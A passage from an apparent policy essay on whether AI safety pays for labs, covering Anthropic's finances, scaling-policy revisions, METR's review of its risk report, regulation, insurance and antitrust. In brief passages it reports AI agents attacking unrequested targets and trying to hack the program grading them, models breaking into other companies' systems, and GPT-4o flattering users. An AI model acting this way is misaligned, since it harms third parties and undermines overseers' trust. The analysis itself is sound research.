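Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic might praise the practice because they have to fit the company's culture. A rival that hears this praise will then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The mistake is mostly harmless for the public, since the rival still adopts the practice. But the possibility of such praise makes Amodei's anecdotes weaker evidence that safety attracts staff.

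The strategy therefore assumes that safety brings in business and that rivals will follow. The second assumption weakens the first, because Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic's safety practices, and copying erodes a competitive advantage. So Anthropic has to keep finding new practices or accept that its lead in safety will earn it little.

Anthropic is also an imperfect test case because it isn't purely profit-seeking. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters,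 and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

Anthropic may keep up a costly safety measure out of conviction rather than for profit. But if it drops a measure under commercial pressure, a lab that cares less about safety probably won't sustain that measure either.

### Did safety win business?

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times what it was a year earlier. But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

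The operating loss had little to do with safety. Anthropic attributes it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation-matching charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

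These results show that a lab known for caution can compete. Showing that safety caused the growth is much harder. Kramer told King and Pucker that a win-win needs a direct causal link between the social benefit and the company's economics, and Anthropic's sales have other good explanations.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's annualised revenue at $47 billion in late May 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and attributes the growth mainly to business adoption and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Safety may have contributed to both, since businesses want agents that do only what they are told. But a programmer could choose Claude Code simply because it writes good code.

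According to the filing, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times what the same group had spent a year before. The increase is better explained by the models' ability to do far more work for these customers than by Anthropic's reputation for safety, which they already knew about a year earlier. Greater reliability may be part of that ability, in which case some safety work did help, but by improving the product rather than the company's reputation.

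The slowdown in the third quarter suggests the same thing. Anthropic was pursuing the race to the top in both quarters, but its revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second and only $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI had an impressive competitor.

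Customers also cared about price. Price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan reads this as a possible sign of pressure from cheaper competitors. Any buyers who pay extra for a safer lab were too few to keep Anthropic from cutting prices.

Anthropic differs from its rivals in its products, customers and staff as well as in safety, so crediting its growth to safety repeats much the same mistake found in the early wellness studies. Its sales records could provide better evidence. When a customer judged Claude and a rival model about equal in quality and price, the company could check whether safety decided the contract. It could also check whether customers left after it disclosed in July that its models had broken into other companies' systems.

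### When a commitment cost business

The best-known setback came from a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to agree that the American military could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

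Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

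This is a plain loss for Anthropic, and it would count as one under the framework. The benefit to society is harder to estimate because it depends on what other labs do. If another lab sells the government a model for the same purposes, Anthropic will have lost the business and prevented very little of the surveillance. It may still have gained something by making the issue public and by showing recruits that it will accept a loss for a principle.

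A dispute about customers' data got less attention but may be more informative. Many companies had arranged for Anthropic to delete their conversations with Claude immediately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep all prompts to its most capable models, and all the models' responses, for 30 days. Anthropic wanted the records for safety, because criminals who have stolen a company's login details, for example, are hard to catch without monitoring how the account is used.

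Corporate buyers' contracts already showed signs of this conflict between privacy and misuse monitoring. The filing discusses how the retention rule affects the business, and Mowshowitz counts the rule among the reasons for the disappointing third quarter.

Anthropic changed course in September, less than three months after the rule took effect. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), it announced a system that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. The company had designed the system with more than 100 customers, in industries such as banking, health care and law. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use two of the models covered by the rule, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with no data retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November, business customers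 could keep the records on their own servers.

One could see this as a success for shared value, because customers objected to a safety measure and the company found a less burdensome way to get much of the same protection, as its engineers had done with the filters against biological weapons. But for part of the autumn, Anthropic gave up records that it had described as part of its safety work, because important customers didn't want it to have them. The new system will benefit the public as much as the old rule only if Anthropic can spot misuse just as well when the customer holds the records.

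Anthropic held firm against the Pentagon but gave way to its business customers. Principle may explain part of the difference, since few people would consider storing prompts for 30 days as serious as autonomous weapons. Money may also explain part of it, since around 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million in revenue over the previous year, at least $2.5 billion in total, and many companies of that size are particular about their data.

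Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" many times for its mission. Mowshowitz judges that the company sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it, and sometimes doesn't. The two disputes support both descriptions.

### Did rivals follow?

The spread of published safety policies is the best evidence that rivals followed. These policies state which dangerous abilities a lab will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The evaluator METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had policies by March 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

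At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. Governments had organised the summit, so the companies were responding to political pressure as well as to Anthropic's example.

METR also counted how many of the twelve policies contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
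| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The pattern is roughly what a commercial test would predict. Nearly every company promised to protect its weights, which it would want to do anyway. Promises to stop developing a model, which could make a company fall behind its competitors, were much less common. Safeguards on released models are an exception, because they appear as often as security although many earn the lab little. The counts also show only that an element is present, and a company that doesn't expect to reach the threshold soon can promise a great deal without giving anything up.

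### How the promises changed

All twelve policies allowed for revision, and the two best-known labs have since revised theirs to make their promises depend more on what competitors do.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much wider by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to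 act.

The third version, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. The old policy required safeguards at each capability level, meant to keep the risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

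Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

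That remaining promise applies only when Anthropic is ahead, which is when restraint does the most good. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab can limit the danger by slowing down only while it leads. But Anthropic's own managers decide whether the company is ahead and how large the risk is, and they have a financial reason to conclude that it is not ahead and that the risk is small.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its earlier Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase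 the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The new version also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk.

Each of these exceptions can be defended on its own. If a competitor already sells a model that helps people make weapons, a second lab does little for the public by withholding a similar one. But the exceptions interact. If five labs each promise strong safeguards unless a rival goes without them, one reckless lab can release the other four from their promises, and the least careful company then sets the standard for all five. Amodei's mechanism instead gives labs a reason to match the most careful one. OpenAI's conditions limit this effect, if it follows them when a release is at stake.

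Anthropic has continued to revise its policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July, less than five months after version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). The changes included new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

On 2 November Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently meet" the research threshold, which its policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Such progress is also the company's commercial goal. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as describing a plan to have AI improve AI, and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A safety policy that treats such progress as a sign of danger therefore works directly against the company's business plan.

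### Where the research goes

The labs' published research offers another way to check whether they work mainly on profitable problems. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Acharya (2024) sorted by type 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Because companies keep some work secret, they also considered how much incentive the labs had to pursue each type of research.

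They found three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of a stronger incentive: the safety of many AI systems acting together, designing systems to be safe from the start, and "model organisms". Model organisms are AI models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study them.

The prediction about model organisms now looks wrong. Anthropic does this kind of work, and has trained a model on 80 flawed tasks to see whether the model would misbehave. A lab's incentives can evidently change within two years. Research with no obvious customer became useful to Anthropic because the company had incidents of its own to explain and its new policy required it to publish arguments about risk.

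The neglect of how AI systems act together looks more harmful. In one of the two events that persuaded Amodei to call for a slowdown, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He writes that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Labs had little commercial reason to study such behaviour before they began selling and using large teams of agents.

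In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, from January 2020 to March 2025, by five AI companies and six American universities. Over time, the companies' research focused more on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and less on problems that appear once people are using a model, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, false statements, copyright, and features that make a product persuasive or addictive.

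Some of those gaps fit a commercial explanation. A lab has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product is addictive or infringes copyright. The gap in published work on false statements doesn't fit, because customers want fewer of them. Labs may be doing that work without publishing it, to keep methods that improve their products from competitors. Counting papers therefore tends to understate the most profitable safety work, and it can't show how a lab divides its whole safety budget.

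### What an outside reviewer found

Customers can reward a lab for being safer only if they can tell that it is. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to help them tell. The main argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's supporting claims include that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that a severe and widespread fault is very unlikely to have escaped its tests, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from many of the remaining faults.

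METR published a review of this argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

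Anthropic deserves some credit because it gave METR access to unflattering material and METR published its conclusions. But the review is discouraging for the race to the top, because a customer who read only the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did after seeing more. If buyers can't see such weaknesses at the lab best known for safety, they can hardly compare it accurately with other labs, and a lab that improved its monitoring would gain few sales from doing so.

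METR's reason for agreeing also won't last long. Limited ability makes a model safer at no extra cost to the lab, but every lab is working to make its models more capable, which will remove that protection.

### From competing on safety to pacing

By September 2026 Amodei himself thought that competing on safety was no longer enough. He wrote that dealing with the risks would take "not just investing in risk prevention" but also pacing the growth of capabilities. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and he was also worried about the swarm of OpenAI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

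He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now believed that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors in October that it would not take the rest of the plan further unless the whole industry did.

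In November, Anthropic went somewhat further. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to impose on every lab.

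He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough estimate using Gan's model with three evenly matched labs, a six-week delay would lower one lab's chance of winning the prize from 33.3 to about 31 percent, an expected loss of about $7 billion on the same invented $300 billion prize. Part of that loss would be worthwhile for the company itself, because theft of its weights could cost it far more.

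The 14-day wait restricts only Anthropic's use of a new model for its own research, so it needn't delay sales. It slows the process that worries Amodei most, but a rival that doesn't adopt the same wait gains two weeks of research for each model.

Some critics think pacing mainly helps Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that his company is winning the race, and that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. In Karpf's view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would revise them if they got in its way. For instance, requiring every lab to run the tests Anthropic already runs costs Anthropic little and its rivals more.

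Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they work inside banks because the government requires it. Karpf expects that evaluators paid a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn would eventually apply for jobs there. METR's critical review in October suggests that outsiders who work closely with Anthropic can still find fault with it. But Anthropic invited them, and no law prevents it from withdrawing the invitation.

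The charge of self-interest is partly fair, since limiting everyone's speed tends to keep the labs in their current order, and Axios had warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. The charge doesn't apply to the six-week delay, which gave rivals time to catch up. Self-interest isn't a decisive objection to the common limits either. Porter and Kramer would expect a company to favour measures that help it, and the public could still gain a great deal if the race slowed down. Karpf notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, who run competing labs, responded favourably to the September essay. His argument about who should write the rules is stronger, because a leading company that writes them can choose the version that hurts it least.

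Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally to Anthropic's effort to stay in the lead. Amodei accepts that the race to the top works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's lead therefore encourages its rivals to build more powerful AI faster as well as to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz thinks that is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a lab can get others to improve their practices from second place. Its influence would be weaker there, and Anthropic would have to tell its new shareholders why it had stopped trying to lead.

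## Can law, insurance or joint rules make costly measures pay?

When Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, its rivals could use those weeks to catch up. A law that imposed the same delay on every lab would have removed most of that disadvantage. Outside rules can change what a lab gains or loses by running a filter against biological weapons, even though they can't make customers want one.

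In the formula, a measure pays when its retained benefit (*r*) is greater than its cost (*c*) plus the cost of delay (*d*). Fines, liability and insurance raise *r* because a lab that takes the measure avoids a payment. Public money for safety research lowers *c*. A common rule lowers *d* because customers have no faster lab to switch to.

If a regulator catches violations with probability *q* and fines each one *F*, a lab gains by obeying when

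*r* + *qF* > *c* + *d*.

In the invented example of the three-month delay, a lab lost $105 million by waiting alone and $15 million when every lab waited. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $210 million to make a lab wait alone, but only $30 million if each lab expects the others to wait too. With weak enforcement, the smaller fine quickly becomes too low, because a lab that thinks its rivals are cheating expects to lose much more than $15 million by waiting.

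A common rule would do little to reduce the invented fraud filter's $20 million loss, because none of that loss comes from delay. Liability would help more. The filter stops $80 million of fraud committed through the lab's own model, so it would break even if courts made labs pay a quarter of such losses.

### What makes a good regulation?

Porter and Kramer thought the design of a regulation decides whether it helps or hinders shared value. Their 2011 article lists the features of a good one:

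- It sets clear, measurable social goals and, where appropriate, prices resources such as water at their true cost.
- It sets a standard of performance and leaves the methods to companies.
- It phases the standard in over a period that suits the industry's investment or product cycle.
- It measures and reports performance in the same way for everyone, with the government helping to pay for reliable benchmark data.
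- It requires prompt reporting of results, which the government can audit when necessary, instead of putting every company through expensive compliance procedures.

They warned that rules which prescribe particular practices block innovation. For example, if a law passed in early 2025 had required the best design then available for Anthropic's filters, it would have locked in a 23.7 percent increase in computing power just before engineers found a design that needed much less. Research on the Porter hypothesis suggests that a well-made standard will make safety cheaper more often than it makes it profitable.

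### The state laws

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. Labs can be fined up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking their own published frameworks.

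New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

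These laws do best at leaving methods open, since each lab writes its own framework, and worst at setting measurable goals. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. A lab could therefore describe a high risk honestly, accept it, and still obey the law.

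By penalizing labs that break their own frameworks, the law gives them a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is harder to break than a precise one. This works against Amodei's hope that labs will compete to make better commitments.

Reporting is only partly uniform. The states set different deadlines, and the labs' frameworks are hard to compare because each lab assesses risk in its own way. The Illinois audits could help, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests. That review found weaknesses in monitoring that readers of the public version could not have seen.

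The fines are probably large enough to make a lab publish a document, which is cheap, but they are far too small to make a delay worth the lost revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes.

### Can a regulator measure the risk of a catastrophe?

Porter and Kramer's list suits pollution well because an inspector can measure what comes out of a pipe, but a regulator can't measure catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes. Suppose a rule requires each lab to keep its chance of causing one below one in a thousand a year. A single lab would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that it met the standard. Combining the records of six labs would reduce that to about 500 years, assuming their models stayed equally dangerous throughout.

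Regulators would have to measure a proxy, such as how often expert attackers get past a filter, how many accounts can reach a model's weights, or how quickly a lab notices that an agent has left its test environment. Such standards can be clear and still let labs choose their methods. But a lab can improve its score without reducing the danger the score is meant to track, much as OpenAI raised its users' approval by making GPT-4o flatter them.

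Another possibility is a "safety case". In the scenario behind Gan's model, the AI Futures Project imagines outside assessors who estimate each company's risk and a government that caps it. The forecasters judge that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. The arrangement closely resembles a performance standard, since a lab could meet the cap in any way that convinced the assessors, but nobody knows how to check the assessors' estimates.

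If they can't, a regulator may do better to prescribe some practices, such as a minimum period of outside testing. Porter and Kramer would dislike the loss of flexibility. But they prefer to judge results, which assumes that the government can still respond to a bad one, and after a catastrophe it may be too late.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a lab pay for harm to others, which moves some of *s*, the benefit to everyone else, into *r*. It stops working when the lab is "judgment-proof", meaning the damage exceeds what it can pay. Insurance might fill this gap, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether it would reduce the harm or only spread the cost.

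Insurance can easily make safety worse, because a company has less reason to prevent accidents once someone else pays for them. Economists call this moral hazard. To counter it, insurers can charge careful customers less, leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect, refuse cover, or reject claims from customers who broke the terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims.

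In an invented example, a lab worth $10 billion could cause an accident that does $50 billion of damage to other people. A safety measure costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the accident by one in a thousand.

| Arrangement | What the measure saves the lab each year | Gain or loss after paying for it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10 million | −$20 million |
| Full insurance, with a price that reflects precautions | $50 million | +$20 million |
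| Full insurance, at the same price whatever the lab does | Nothing | −$30 million |

With liability alone, the lab ignores the $40 billion of a $50 billion loss that it could never pay. An insurer that has to pay all $50 billion, and can see whether the lab takes the measure, will pass the whole saving on in a lower premium. If the insurer can't see whether the lab takes the measure, the lab has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance.

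A good insurer would also help when a manager cuts a security programme and looks prudent because no theft happens for five years. It would raise the premium at the next renewal, so the manager would see the cost of the cut long before a theft.

To judge insurance, Trout first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without it, because insurers can help only where there is a problem to correct. Trout then asks whether insurers would correct it.

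Insurance has little potential to improve safety for minor risks and product accidents, because market forces already add to the pressure from liability. Most false statements by an AI model are in this group, since customers harmed by them will complain or change supplier whether or not the lab is insured. An insurer might still help buyers who can't judge a model's reliability.

Law, insurance or joint rules could help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Trout gives several reasons to expect AI labs to take too little care. Safety research has high upfront costs and benefits rivals that didn't pay for it. Labs are racing for market share. One lab's disaster would damage every lab's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, but each lab bears only part of that loss. Young companies also tend to have overconfident founders.

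Whether insurers would improve safety depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the structure of the market. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread good practices, while others have underpriced risks to win business, accepted superficial compliance, or encouraged customers to hide information.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that a few large AI developers insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would buy cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. They could not use "pure captives", insurers that belong to the company they insure. Trout thinks the requirement would work best if labs were liable even when nobody could prove carelessness, or if the law made one party responsible for all claims.

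The insurers' failures help explain several parts of this design. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut. It could pay for safety research that helps all its customers, because it would save on claims from all of them. In a mutual, each lab would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want to know how careful they were, whereas a lab with a captive insurer would mostly be paying premiums to itself.

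Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might benefit from a larger insurance market but did not fund the research.

Even a well-designed insurance scheme is limited by how much the insurer can pay. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion lab and a $100 trillion catastrophe, a measure that cost $3 billion was worth only $1 billion to the lab. For each $1 trillion of cover, the measure would also save the lab $1 billion in premiums. The lab would therefore need $2 trillion of cover to break even, from an insurer able to pay that much. Insurance is better suited to disasters that would bankrupt a lab but not its insurer, and it can't cover human extinction because no one would be left to make a claim.

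### What may competitors agree on?

Two pieces of Porter and Kramer's advice can conflict for AI labs. They wrote that major competitors may need to work together on "precompetitive" conditions, which affect every company in the industry before they compete for customers. In the same article, they called strict antitrust policy essential because it makes companies share the benefits of their success with customers, suppliers and workers.

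Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways labs could cooperate. They could test one another's models, report near misses, share safety methods, pool computing power for tests, set technical standards, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Most of these lower *c*, since labs avoid paying separately for the same work. A pause lowers *d*, but it is the form of cooperation the law is least likely to allow.

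*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause by AI labs could violate American antitrust law. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harms. A joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, which is one of the classic offences. A federal law guarantees that courts will judge joint research by the second, more lenient method, and it limits damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

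Labs may avoid cooperating even where the law would allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. OpenAI also promises in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to AGI first. Felstead thinks that keeping this promise could itself amount to an illegal agreement.

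Officials have reason to suspect collusion if AI labs agree to slow down. In Gan's model, each lab more than triples in value when all three slow down together, and an antitrust lawyer would assume that competitors in any other industry who gained that much by agreeing to do less had formed a cartel.

The labs in the model gain mainly from being more likely to survive, though, not from charging more. They also shift computing power from research to serving customers, so customers get more use of today's AI systems but wait longer for better ones. Gan thinks this supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But because the model has no prices, it can't show that customers would be better off, or that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

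Felstead proposes narrow changes. Congress could allow a joint pause that responds to a specific danger, lasts for a limited time and is open to review. It could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could also restore the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. By "moat-digging", the administration means that the companies want protection from competitors. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

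New guidelines may be easier to get than a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), he also helps lead the White House group on AI.

A law that required every lab to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

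### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to put four layers of control in place:

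1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties or penalties, though it leaves room for governments to turn the steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

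The Accord originally had no dates, but the White House announced some in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committee's deadline is the least firm. Companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work.

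The Accord keeps any company from falling far behind its competitors by hiring an auditor, because they all take on similar costs at the same time. But the companies write their own minimum standards and don't have to publish what the auditors find. Customers would therefore give a careful lab little credit for a good audit, and a careless lab could keep a bad one private.

Gan argues that the Accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much computing power to put into research on stronger models. Speeding up still improves a lab's odds of winning the prize by as much as it would without the Accord. The audits could still reduce the danger if they made labs spend more on safety. The table compares the effect of higher safety spending with that of limits on research. The period lengths again come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

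| Rule for all three labs | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None (5% of computing power goes to safety) | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% goes to safety | about 17 months | 68% |
| 25% goes to safety | about 16 months | 54% |
| Research limited to 10% | about 28 months | 52% |
| Research limited to 5% | about 33 months | 40% |
| The common rule, research limited to 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

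The Accord sets no target for how much computing power labs devote to safety. If it led them to devote five times as much of their computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall by 21 percentage points, even though the labs would again respond to the lower danger by going faster. That is about as much as the chance would fall from limiting research to 10 percent.

The 25 percent row also shows a weakness of the model. The labs put the remaining 75 percent into research and leave nothing for customers, because revenue during the takeoff period doesn't count in their payoff. A real lab with investors to satisfy would probably put less into research.

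Gan's model also leaves out one way auditors might slow a race. They could tell rival labs, or a body the labs trusted, how fast each company was advancing. This would provide the openness that helps restraint last in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Under the Accord, the auditors' task is to check safety controls instead.

### Rules about speed

Amodei's proposals for Congress deal directly with the speed of AI development. In November he named five elements of a law. Three would make labs assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The other two are pacing and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would get ahead.

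His first three elements are like the Accord, but with legal force. They would raise every lab's costs and give outsiders more information, but a lab would still gain as much by going faster. The last two would lower *d*. Amodei has said that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, and Gan's figures are broadly consistent with that. In those figures, the best rule that adds no more than 12 months to the takeoff period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

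Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. Stronger state laws would stay in force. The proposals differ in how much they would change a lab's calculation:

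- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Unless the regulator often used its power to block models, the measures that lose money today would go on losing money.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model. Every lab would then face a wait, so a careful one would lose less by testing for longer. The effect on the race would be weaker if labs could go on using unapproved models in their own research.
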